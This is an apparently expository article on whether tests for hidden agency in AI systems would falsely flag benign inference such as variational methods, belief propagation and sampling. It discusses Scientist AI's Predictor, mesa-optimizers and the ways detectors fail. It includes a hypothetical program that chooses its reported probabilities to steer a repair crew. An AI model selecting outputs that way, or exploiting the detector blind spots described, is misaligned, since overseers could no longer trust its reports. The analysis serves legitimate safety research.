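# False alarms from benign probabilistic inference in tests for hidden agency

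## What agency detectors look for and why inference can set them off

An agency detector is a test meant to show that an AI system selects its outputs to bring about outcomes. Some detectors examine a network's internal activity, and others examine only its behaviour. Safety researchers want these tests because training can leave a network with hidden agency, meaning goals that its designers never specified. But a system with no goals may still search and optimize. Finding the explanation that best fits a body of evidence is often a hard search problem, and a detector that reacts to search will also react to this kind of inference.

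### The proposal that needs a detector

The problem is most pressing for Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes as an alternative to AI agents. Its world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories, with more weight on the better ones. Bengio and colleagues want the system to speed up human research and help people build smarter AI more safely. They also want it to serve as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A guardrail with goals of its own could approve actions because they served those goals.

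Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the idea into a formal safety argument about one component, the Predictor. It takes a statement such as "it rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and returns a probability that the statement is true. Training scores the Predictor on how well it explains a fixed dataset and never on what happens after people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance. The work was published by LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, with an accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The announcement uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-seeking that no one asked for and that may not show in the system's answers, which the design should prevent. It also describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions,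 not an absolute guarantee.

The central theorem bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained networks with similar loss (error on the training objective), and the factor by which training could raise that share. The paper argues that both are small but acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly in practice. It also acknowledges a remaining concern, an "implementation-level inner optimizer in Q's weights", where Q is the Predictor. Such an optimizer would give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. The paper replies that the optimizer would have to either reveal itself in those explanations or maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which the training objective penalizes.

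That reply is reasonable, but it depends on the claim that such patterns are rare. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experiments could refute this claim but not certify it. Anyone who doubts the claim will want to examine the network's internals.

### A leaking valve

A small example shows what the Predictor is supposed to compute. A pipe has two valves, A and B, and exactly one of them leaks. Before anyone looks, each valve has a 0.5 probability of being the one that leaks. These probabilities are the prior. An inspector then finds a damp patch on the wall, which is four times as likely to appear if A leaks as if B does. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true.

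Bayes' rule says to multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and then rescale so that the results add up to one. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so 4 and 1 will do:

P(A | sign) = (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8

The resulting posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence, is 0.8 for valve A and 0.2 for valve B. In Scientist AI the hypotheses are theories about how the world works, and the prior assigns higher probability to those with shorter descriptions. Ten extra bits of description cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024.

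A program looking for a leak can check every explanation when a plant has two valves. With 40 valves, any combination of which might leak, there are 2^40 possible explanations, about 1.1 trillion, and a program that must answer quickly has to search for the good ones instead of scoring them all. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem in their 2025 proposal. To calculate how probable rain is, given that the grass is wet, a system must weigh every other cause, from snow to sprinklers, and the exact sum is infeasible to compute for realistic questions. They would therefore train a neural network to approximate the answer. They would also let it spend extra computation refining its predictions, in a way they compare to the tree search in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. A system meant to have no goals would then contain machinery that resembles a planner's.

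### When a diagnosis counts as optimization

Much of the vocabulary for hidden optimizers comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar" for elements that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

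A program for the 40-valve plant could propose combinations of leaks, multiply prior by likelihood for each, and keep the best combination it finds. It would be searching a space of combinations for ones that score high on an explicit objective, so a network that learned this procedure in training would exactly fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer. It would fit even though a diagnosis is something a system concludes rather than something it does, like a policy, plan or strategy, because a diagnosis is also an output. Hubinger and colleagues also count learning algorithms as optimizers, although these search through network weights, which are closer to hypotheses than to plans.

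Later papers use the term in this broad sense. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, as a possible form of mesa-optimization. It finds overwhelming evidence that transformers, the networks behind language models, can solve simple supervised tasks that way. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) derives a condition under which a one-layer transformer trained to predict sequences becomes a mesa-optimizer, though such a model is too simple to be suspected of scheming.

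Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their main concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search provides enough structure to expect such an objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A detector built on their search-based definition relies on the same assumption.

The purpose of a search is what matters for safety. Search over explanations uses optimization or sampling to find hypotheses that fit fixed evidence, while search over outcomes uses them to find outputs whose expected effects score well. Suppose a repair crew replaces valve A only if the reported probability for A exceeds some threshold. An inference program reports 0.8 regardless of what the crew will do. A steering program, whose objective is to get valve A replaced, predicts the crew's reaction to each possible report and prints one that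 works. If the crew acts only above 0.9, the steering program might print 0.91. If the crew acts above 0.75, it may well print 0.8, the same answer as the inference program, but it selects that number for its effect on the crew rather than its fit to the evidence.

The steering program and the 40-valve diagnosis program both run a loop that proposes candidates, scores them and keeps the best. A detector that responds only to this loop cannot distinguish the two programs. The diagnosis program does benign inference, meaning that it searches over explanations and nothing selects the result for its effects on the world. But finding inference in a network does not rule out steering, because a steering program usually needs inference too, at least to predict what the crew will do.

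In 2026, Bengio and colleagues drew the same boundary, between predicting the consequences of actions and making predictions in order to influence outcomes. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that a system "cares" about the downstream consequences of its outputs if those consequences in some way influence the outputs. Taken literally, this would include a Predictor asked to forecast the effects of its own answer, even if it favours none of them.

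### Four kinds of detector

**Probes for internal search** test a network for the components of a search, such as candidates, scores and the best candidate so far. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) describes a related probe that reads goals. It identifies 122 attention heads, components that carry information between positions in a text, whose combined output encodes the next sub-task in a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Three tokens before the model began writing the code for that sub-task, a description read from these heads at least partly matched the coming operation more than 90% of the time. Transplanting the signal into a program in another language usually triggered the same operation. The sub-tasks were harmless and came from the prompt. An inference network that checks valves one at a time could plausibly carry a similar marker for the valve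 to check next, and a probe of this kind might well classify it as a goal.

**Classifiers trained on network internals** learn to tell two groups of models apart. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on one random token per sequence and others feedback on every token. They used sparse feedback as a proxy for goal-directedness, on the theory that a policy must look far ahead to do well on rare rewards. The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a second dataset, where it ranked one-token models highest, followed by ten-token models and then the rest. The underlying definition expresses the score as odds, so a probability of 0.8 that a system belongs to the more goal-directed group gives a score of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

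This classifier has been shown only to detect sparse feedback. The language-model experiment included no model known to pursue a goal or certified to lack one, and Xu and Rivera concede that ground truth for goal-directedness is hard to establish. A pure predictor that learned from rare outcomes might also score high.

**Behavioural scores of goal-directedness** measure how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses one such measure, from Matt MacDermott and colleagues. A mouse that always takes the best path to the cheese gets the maximum score for wanting cheese, and a mouse that wanders at random gets the minimum. But a mouse that wants the cheese and cannot solve the maze may also score low. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model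 Agents* (2026) begins with standard capability tests. It also supplements the behavioural results with probes of the agent's activations. Capability tests don't prevent the opposite error, which is attributing a goal to a system that lacks it. If the supposed goal is accuracy, every good predictor appears to pursue it, because a system that did pursue accuracy would give the same reports, such as 0.8 for valve A.

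**Causal tests** change how a system's actions affect the world and check whether its behaviour changes in response. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow of water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. The same test distinguishes the two valve programs. If the crew's threshold moves from 0.75 to 0.9 and both programs know this, the steering program changes its report while the inference program still reports 0.8.

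It seems right to ask whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues note that an existing thermostat will not adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, whereas its designer would have built it differently, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. Most trained networks likewise adapt only through retraining. But a retrained predictor also changes its answers when the world changes, simply because its evidence has changed.

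Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behavioural nor internal tests measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits the system. In a maze with no cheese, for instance, every path is equally good, so seeking looks the same as wandering. If there were no fact about whether a system is goal-directed, "false alarm" would have no fixed meaning. The objection is weaker for systems built to a known design. Whoever wrote the inference program for the valves knows that it never takes the crew's reaction into account, which is enough to call an alarm on it a mistake.

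### What false alarms cost

An alarm on a system that lacks the property under test is a false positive. To measure how often a detector produces them, researchers need negative controls, which are systems they know to lack the property. A lookup table would set off almost no probe for search, but that wouldn't show whether the same probe would wrongly flag a network that searches hard for explanations. A good decoy can outscore the real mechanism. In *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026), which tests for a different property, a baseline measure gave a decoy 4.107 and the planted mechanism 3.074.

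Developers may accept some false alarms in order to catch a real optimizer, especially if alarms are easy to follow up. But they can tolerate only so many, because a false alarm can lead them to reject a safe system. A laboratory that discards a harmless Predictor loses its guardrail, and it may then deploy the agents that the guardrail was supposed to check. Repeated false alarms also gradually erode trust in the detector. Engineers who have traced a dozen alarms back to ordinary inference will be inclined to explain away the next one, even though it may have come from a real optimizer.

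## Variational inference and message passing

What a detector finds in an inference program depends on which algorithm the program runs. A program can score two explanations in full, but with 40 valves it has to approximate, and the standard approximations work in very different ways. Some improve an explicit objective step by step, while others reach much the same answer without using one.

### The evidence lower bound

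Variational inference picks a simple distribution q over the possible explanations and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, a review for statisticians, describe this as turning inference into an optimization problem. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise:

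KL = E_q[ln q(z) − ln p(z | x)]

Here z is an explanation, x is the evidence, and E_q is an average over explanations weighted by q. The formula contains the posterior p(z | x), which is exactly what the program doesn't have. But Bayes' rule says that the posterior equals p(z, x) / p(x), the prior times the likelihood divided by the total probability of the evidence. Substituting this gives

KL = E_q[ln q(z) − ln p(z, x)] + ln p(x)

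The last term is usually too expensive to compute, but it does not depend on q. The rest of the right-hand side, with its sign flipped, is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = E_q[ln p(z, x) − ln q(z)]

so that

ln p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL

The left-hand side is fixed, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount and moves q closer to the posterior. The divergence cannot be negative, so the ELBO is a lower bound on the log probability of the evidence.

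For the two valves, Bayes' rule needed only the ratio of the likelihoods, but the bound needs their actual values. Say the damp patch has probability 0.8 if valve A leaks and 0.2 if B leaks. With even priors, p(z, x) is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, and p(x) is 0.5. If q gives each valve 0.5, then

ELBO = 0.5 × ln(0.4 / 0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −0.916

If q gives A 0.8, then

ELBO = 0.8 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.1 / 0.2) = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693

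This equals ln p(x), so the divergence is zero and q is the posterior. Past that point the bound falls again. The steering program printed 0.91 to move a cautious crew, and at that value the bound is about −0.739.

This formula doesn't include the crew's threshold. A program that maximizes the ELBO does optimize an objective, but that objective depends only on a model, the evidence and q. To distinguish this program from one that steers, a detector would have to work out what the objective depends on.

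### Coordinate ascent

With 40 valves, a full table for q would need an entry for every combination of leaks. The most common shortcut, the mean-field approximation, treats the unknowns as independent of one another, so that 40 probabilities suffice. Coordinate ascent then updates these one at a time while it holds the others still. Blei and colleagues derive a formula that gives the best value for each unknown directly:

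q_j(z_j) ∝ exp(E_−j[ln p(z_j, z_−j, x)])

The update for each unknown takes the log of the joint probability, averages it over the current beliefs about every other unknown, then exponentiates and rescales the result. An update never lowers the ELBO.

Suppose now that both valves may leak, or neither. Given the evidence, the probability is 0.475 for A alone, 0.475 for B alone, 0.025 for both and 0.025 for neither. Write b for the current probability that B leaks. The update then sets the log-odds that A leaks to (1 − 2b) × ln 19. If b starts at 0.4, the first update puts A at 0.64. B then drops to 0.30, A rises to 0.76, and the two eventually settle at about 0.92 for A and 0.08 for B. If b starts at 0.6, the final values are swapped. The correct probability is 0.5 for each valve, but a distribution that treats the valves as independent cannot represent that a leak in one makes a leak in the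 other unlikely, so the algorithm settles on one of them.

Such local optima are common. Blei and colleagues ran coordinate ascent on a model of image data from ten random starting points and reached a different value of the ELBO each time. If a program keeps reporting 0.92 for valve A when the evidence supports 0.5, an auditor could easily conclude that it wants valve A replaced, even though the error comes from a starting value and a restrictive approximation.

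The textbook version of the algorithm computes the ELBO once per sweep through the unknowns, but only to decide when to stop, and the updates don't use the value. An engineer could remove that calculation, run a fixed 50 sweeps, and in most cases get practically the same answer. When the full ELBO takes too long to compute, Blei and colleagues suggest monitoring predictions on a small held-out dataset instead. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires the system to explicitly represent an objective, and whether this algorithm does so could depend on its stopping rule.

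### Encoders and refinement

Coordinate ascent has to start again for every new plant. So does gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the parameters of q a small step up the slope of the ELBO. Amortized inference avoids this by training a neural network, the encoder, to map the evidence directly to the parameters of q. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to make the ELBO high on average across many examples. The trained encoder could then take an inspector's notes on a damp patch and return 0.8 for valve A in a single pass.

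Amortized variational inference moves the optimization into training. *Fast and Robust Likelihood-Guided Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Amortized Variational Inference* (2026), which applies the idea to restoring degraded images, describes minimizing the objective in a dedicated training phase instead. A probe of the finished encoder as it runs would probably find no objective and no loop. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the encoder is closer to a bottle cap, which has been optimized to hold water in but does no optimizing itself, than to an optimizer.

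A single encoder can also handle many different statistical models. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained one network that takes a description of the model along with the data. Its approximations were competitive across varying priors, likelihoods and numbers of unknowns, and took much less computation than a standard sampler or a fresh variational fit for each task. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, avoided the ELBO even in training by training a transformer on simulated pairs of datasets and hidden variables. On new datasets, it produced posterior samples very similar to those from an established sampling algorithm. A numerical solver generates each sample by following a learned flow in steps from random noise to a plausible explanation. The computation is therefore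 iterative, but no step involves scoring the explanation so far.

A probe that detects nothing is weak evidence of harmlessness, though, because systems that choose actions can also work in one pass. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) applies the same distinction to distributions over actions. A policy can run an optimization for each situation or map the situation directly to an action.

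An encoder's output usually falls somewhat short of the best available q. Researchers call this shortfall the amortization gap. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, illustrate it with a single image of a handwritten digit and a model with two hidden variables. The encoder got close to the optimum in one pass, and gradient ascent got closer after many iterations. Hybrid methods start from the encoder's output and refine it for the case at hand.

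*ELPAC* (2026), a model that assigns patients to a subtype and a stage of progression, offers this refinement as an option. It freezes the parameters that all patients share, starts from the encoder's estimate of one patient's stage, and optimizes that estimate on the patient's own data, without labels or retraining. Both the objective and the agreement between estimated and true stages improved at every number of steps tested. After 50 steps, staging had improved in every synthetic replicate and the subtype estimates had stayed stable. The same trained network would therefore look like a plain encoder at zero steps and like an optimizer at 50, so a detector of repeated improvement could change its verdict when a doctor runs more steps to get a more accurate estimate. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) uses a similar design, in which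 a fast encoder proposes a code for the input and a few updates derived from the full objective then adjust it.

Marino and colleagues went further and trained a network to do the refining. At each step it receives the current estimate λ and the gradient of the ELBO, and it outputs the next estimate:

λ_(t+1) = f_t(∇ELBO_t, λ_t; φ)

where φ stands for the network's trained weights. In a model with Gaussian distributions, the gradient for the mean of q combines two errors, one for how badly the current estimate reconstructs the data and one for how far it strays from the prior. The first pulls the estimate towards the data and the second pulls it back towards the prior. A variant of the method feeds in the errors themselves instead of the gradient.

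Of the methods here, Marino and colleagues' method most closely resembles a mesa-optimizer. A probe of their network would find error signals that tend to shrink from step to step, and a planner that compares the present state with a goal might have very similar signals. But the network reduces its error by changing its estimate to fit a fixed observation, whereas a planner looks for outputs that would change the world to fit its goal.

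### Belief propagation on a chain

Belief propagation is another way to compute the posterior. It works on a graph that represents a probability distribution, with unknowns as nodes and links between those that directly depend on each other. The best-known graph of this kind is a Bayes net. Neighbouring nodes exchange messages, each a short list of numbers measuring how well each state of the receiving node fits the information on the sender's side of the graph.

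Suppose the water in the valve example has to pass through a cavity behind the wall. The example then becomes a chain of three variables: which valve leaks, whether the cavity is wet, and whether the wall is damp. The cavity is wet with probability 0.875 if A leaks and 0.125 if B leaks. The wall is damp with probability 0.9 if the cavity is wet and 0.1 if it is dry.

The inspector sees the patch, so the wall sends the cavity the message 0.9 for wet and 0.1 for dry. The cavity combines this with its link to the valves and passes on one number for each valve:

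A: 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8

B: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2

These are the two likelihoods from the ELBO example. Multiplying them by the even prior and rescaling gives 0.8 for valve A, as before.

Messages also run the other way. The valve node tells the cavity what to expect before anyone looks at the wall:

wet: 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5

Dry also gets 0.5. Multiplying these equal values by the message from the wall, 0.9 for wet and 0.1 for dry, gives the cavity a 0.9 probability of being wet.

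The cavity's message to the valves leaves out the information it received from them, because otherwise the prior would return to its source and be counted twice. With this rule, one pass in each direction gives the exact posterior for every variable in the chain. The work grows with the number of links, so a chain of 40 two-state variables needs 39 messages in each direction instead of a sum over 2^40 combinations. The program never proposes and scores a complete explanation.

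### Loops and the Bethe free energy

On a graph with loops, belief propagation can count the same evidence more than once. For example, suppose three wall panels form a ring, and each link gives agreement (both damp or both dry) nine times the weight of disagreement. A sensor on the first panel favours damp by four to one, and nobody has inspected the other two. The exact probability that the first panel is damp is 0.8, because the rest of the ring favours neither state. Belief propagation settles at about 0.96, because the sensor's reading travels round the ring in both directions and is treated as new evidence when it returns to the first panel.

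Belief propagation on such graphs seems at first to optimize nothing in particular. Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004), in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, showed that there is a quantity behind it. When the messages stop changing, the algorithm has reached a fixed point, and these fixed points correspond to stationary points of the Bethe free energy, places where its slope is zero subject to the constraints on the beliefs. The quantity comes from statistical physics:

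F = Σ_a Σ b_a ln(b_a / f_a) − Σ_i (d_i − 1) Σ b_i ln b_i

Each factor a is a table f_a that links some of the variables, and b_a is the current joint belief about those variables. The belief about variable i alone is b_i, and d_i is the number of factors that include it. The inner sums run over the possible states. The first term counts the uncertainty about each variable once for every factor that includes it, and the second term corrects for this.

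*New Understanding of the Bethe Approximation and the Replica Method* (2013) derives the fixed-point equations of belief propagation by adding constraints that make the beliefs of overlapping factors agree, then setting the derivatives to zero. On a graph without loops, the minimum of F is the negative log probability of the evidence. For the valve chain, this minimum is 0.693, the negative of the maximum ELBO.

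The result is weaker for graphs with loops. *Loop Calculus for Non-Binary Alphabets using Concepts from Information Geometry* (2013) notes that belief propagation may never converge, and that if it does, the fixed point need not be the global minimum. According to *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022), updating a message sets one component of the gradient to zero while everything else stays fixed. This often lowers the free energy, but it is not a step of gradient descent.

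The algorithm never computes or stores the free energy, F, or compares its value before and after an update. Each node multiplies, adds and rescales the messages it receives from its neighbours, and a probe inside the system would find only these messages. But an analyst who has the whole graph can calculate F after every round, and a plot of those values may well look like optimization.

### What a detector would find

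At the opposite extreme, one handwriting classifier shows every sign of search at once. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) wanted a classifier that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could not easily fool. They trained a separate generative model for each of the ten digits and used no encoder at test time, because an encoder is itself a network that such changes can fool. For each new image, their program tries 8,000 random points in each model's hidden space, keeps the best one, and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent on a version of the ELBO. It then compares the ten resulting scores to choose a digit, so classifying one image takes 80,000 random candidates and 500 gradient steps.

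The table compares how these algorithms would look to detectors that search for an explicit objective, for repeated improvement, or for competing candidates.

| Algorithm | Explicit objective | Repeated improvement | Competing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ascent | Only if the program computes the ELBO to decide when to stop | Yes | No, it keeps a single estimate |
| One-pass encoder | Only in training | No | No |
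| Encoder with refinement | Yes, or at least its gradient or errors | Yes | Usually not |
| Belief propagation on a chain | No | No, one pass each way is enough | Only a weight for each state of each variable |
| Belief propagation with loops | No | Often, but only to an analyst who calculates the free energy | Only a weight for each state of each variable |
| Classifier by Schott and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

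The last column is less clear-cut than it looks, because a probe trained to find options with scores attached could easily respond to a node that stores probabilities, such as 0.8 for valve A and 0.2 for valve B.

All of these programs do benign inference, so every "yes" in the table marks a possible false alarm. A one-pass encoder and the handwriting classifier can solve the same inference problem from the same evidence, so it would be a mistake to read the encoder's row as the safest. The two programs differ in when the optimization happens and how much of it they repeat for each input.

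A poster on an online AI alignment forum asked whether an AI would be a mesa-optimizer if its model of the world were a Bayes net that answered queries by message passing. Message passing is arguably an optimization algorithm, but humans presumably wrote it. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the system should not count as a mesa-optimizer, because belief propagation doesn't explicitly represent an objective and because, if programmers wrote the message-passing code, training did not produce whatever optimizer it contains. The second reason also excludes the classifier by Schott and colleagues, whose search loop is ordinary code. A network that had learned the same loop in training would qualify as a mesa-optimizer.

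The questioner also asked whether the message passing might encode a different optimizer, which seems the more important worry. Training would presumably fill in the tables that define the messages, and a large enough net could use them to carry out calculations that its programmers never intended. An investigator who has established that a system runs belief propagation knows how it combines numbers, but not whether those numbers help to pick an answer because of the effects that answer would have.

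### Transformers as belief propagation

This distinction would become urgent if transformers turned out to be message-passing systems themselves. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, March 2026) presents a proof that this is true of sigmoid transformers, whose feed-forward layers use a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. According to the paper, every such transformer performs weighted belief propagation on an implicit graph, one round per layer, whether its weights are trained, constructed or random. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

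The construction turns each position in the text into a variable. Attention supplies the links. The feed-forward layer then combines two incoming beliefs, m0 and m1, into a new one:

new belief = σ(w0 × logit(m0) + w1 × logit(m1) + c)

Here logit(m) is the log-odds ln(m / (1 − m)), σ is the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds back into a probability, and w0, w1 and c are weights. If w0 and w1 are 1 and c is 0, this is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence and an even prior. For example, if two signs each give valve A a probability of 0.8, each has odds of four to one. These multiply to 16 to one, so the new belief is about 0.94.

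Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because the graph is constructed so that the two computations coincide. Coppola answers the objection that this makes the theorem trivial by arguing that the content lies in the identification itself, since the transformer's parts line up with the steps of belief propagation even though nobody designed it that way. That is a fair point about the architecture, but it explains little about what any particular network does. If w0 is changed to −2 and the second input stays neutral at 0.5, a 0.8 belief that valve A leaks becomes 0.06, so the network now treats evidence for a leak as evidence against one. It still satisfies the theorem, because the implicit graph changes along with the weights, but that graph no longer describes the plant.

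The theorem also uses a looser version of belief propagation than the valve chain does. In Coppola's definition, a node collects its neighbours' current beliefs, whereas a standard message leaves out what the recipient contributed. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer and recalculates its attention for every input, so the implicit graph will generally change from one layer to the next, and there may be no single Bethe free energy for the layers to approach.

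Fu (2026), in *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models*, interprets the same architecture as a different algorithm, in which attention approximates max-product belief propagation and successive layers also re-estimate the model's parameters. In max-product belief propagation, a message keeps the score of the best explanation instead of adding up the scores of all of them. The derivation assumes that links between pairs of variables are a good enough approximation, and that each log message has a simple curved shape around its peak. Both interpretations fit the same architecture, which suggests that the choice of algorithm is partly the analyst's.

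Coppola's theorem can't be used to detect agency or rule it out, because it applies to every sigmoid transformer, including an untrained one with random weights. A detector that treated belief propagation as a warning sign would raise an alarm on all of them. An investigator who used the theorem to dismiss alarms, on the grounds that the network is only doing inference, would dismiss every alarm, including those on planted optimizers. Coppola also proves that transformers run in a loop can simulate any Turing machine, including one that runs a planning program. A sigmoid transformer that planned would still fit the theorem's description of belief propagation.

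Another theorem in the same paper is more selective. If a sigmoid transformer computes exact posteriors for all inputs on a graph specified in advance, then its weights must have the form that exact belief propagation requires: w0 and w1 equal to 1, c equal to 0, and attention that picks out the right neighbours. Random weights would almost never pass that test. But the test requires a specified graph to supply the correct answers, and a general-purpose language model doesn't come with one.

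Coppola's main experiment shows that accurate answers do not identify the algorithm that produced them. After training on 18,000 small random graphs, a transformer with about 5,000 parameters estimated the posteriors of 2,000 new ones with an average error of 0.00075. But the network used ReLU activations, which the theorems do not cover. Coppola acknowledges that it found some way to compute the right posteriors and that its internal quantities may not be those of belief propagation.

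## Sampling, and planning written as inference

Samplers are inference programs that hold one explanation at a time and repeatedly move to another. They are closer than message passing to the propose-and-score loop that the 40-valve diagnosis program shares with the steering program. The same sampler chooses actions if it is given a different score.

### The Metropolis algorithm

The oldest of these algorithms comes from a physics paper, *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* (Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues, 1953), which calculates the properties of a substance from the interactions of its molecules. Each arrangement of the molecules has a weight of exp(−E/kT), where E is its energy, T is the temperature and k is a constant. When the molecules are tightly packed, averaging over random arrangements wastes most of the computation, because nearly all of them have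 negligible weight. The algorithm instead visits arrangements in proportion to their weights, so a plain average over the visits gives the properties.

For inference, the energy is the negative log of prior times likelihood. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Propose a random change to the current explanation, such as switching one of the 40 valves from sound to leaking.
2. Divide the probability of the new explanation by that of the old one.
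3. If the ratio is at least one, move to the new explanation. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. Record the current explanation, even if it is the old one again.

Jorgensen's *Perspective on "Equation of state calculations by fast computing machines"* summarizes the third step as an acceptance probability of min[1, p_new / p_old].

Suppose the two valves have posteriors of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the program always proposes the other valve. It always accepts a move from B to A, and it accepts a move from A to B with probability 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. It therefore stays at A for four steps on average and at B for one, so it spends 80% of its time at A. The procedure's fourth step counts the old explanation again because a list of only the accepted moves would alternate between A and B and give each valve 0.5.

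The program doesn't need the total probability of the evidence, because it uses only the ratio of prior times likelihood for B to prior times likelihood for A, which is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

A probe for internal search would find almost everything it was built to detect in this program, including a current candidate, a rival, a comparison of their scores and a choice between them. The only unusual feature is that the program regularly moves from a better explanation to a worse one. Some optimizers also do this to escape local optima, so an auditor couldn't conclude from this alone that the program isn't optimizing.

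### Lowering the temperature

In *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) turned the Metropolis algorithm into an optimizer. They used it to place and wire computer components, and to find short routes for a travelling salesman through up to several thousand cities. The method starts at a high temperature, where the program accepts most moves, and cools gradually until it accepts hardly any that make the score worse.

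In the valve example, a temperature T raises the acceptance ratio to the power 1/T. At temperature 1, the program accepts the move from A to B with probability 0.25, and the odds in favour of A are 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the acceptance probability is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the odds are 16 to 1. At temperature 0.1, the odds exceed a million to one, so the program in effect stops sampling and reports only the best explanation.

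The code is the same at every temperature, and an observer may not be able to infer the temperature from the program's behaviour. With an even prior, a sampler at temperature 0.5 given one damp patch behaves exactly like a sampler at temperature 1 given two independent damp patches. A detector that measured how strongly a program favours its top candidate could therefore misclassify extra evidence as harder optimization. The sampler at temperature 0.5 is still only searching over explanations, though it gives too high a probability to valve A.

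### Sampling as descent

Sampling at temperature 1 also optimizes something, even though the program never settles on one explanation. The probability distribution over which explanation it holds moves closer to the posterior. Suppose the program starts at A or B with equal probability. It is at A with probability 0.875 after one step, 0.781 after two, and 0.805 after three. The KL divergence between this distribution and the posterior falls from 0.223 to 0.020 after one step and 0.001 after two. The initial divergence of 0.223 is also the gap between the ELBO at 0.5 and its maximum at 0.8. Variational inference closes that gap by adjusting q, while the sampler closes it without storing q.

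For continuous unknowns, such as the rate of a leak, the standard example is Langevin dynamics. In its simplest practical form, each step moves the current value x a little way towards higher probability and then adds random noise:

x_(k+1) = x_k − ε∇f(x_k) + √(2ε) z_k

Here f is the negative log of the target probability, ε is the step size, and z_k is noise drawn afresh from a normal distribution at each step. Without the noise, this would be ordinary gradient descent on f to the nearest peak of the probability.

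Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1999), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, proved that the continuous version of this process is also a steepest descent of the free energy in the space of distributions. The free energy is the average of f minus the temperature times the entropy. At temperature 1 it equals the KL divergence from the target, up to a constant. Which direction is steepest depends on how distance is defined, and they used the Wasserstein metric, which measures how much probability has to move and how far.

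In *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures*, Wibisono (2018) points out that the target is the only stationary point of the divergence, even when the target has several peaks. Coordinate ascent could settle permanently on one of two equally likely valves, but a Langevin sampler will eventually visit both peaks, though the crossing may take a very long time. Wibisono also shows that the practical version, which takes finite steps, misses the target slightly. For a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a step size of 0.1, it settles at a variance of about 1.053.

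Maas (2011), in *Gradient flows of the entropy for finite Markov chains*, extended the result to systems with a finite number of states. The ordinary Wasserstein metric fails for these systems, so Maas constructed a new one. One worked case has two states, with transition rate p from the first to the second and q back, and the long-run probability of the first state is q / (p + q). If p is 0.25 and q is 1, this gives 0.8, so the valve sampler is an instance of the theorem, provided it moves at random times instead of at regular ticks.

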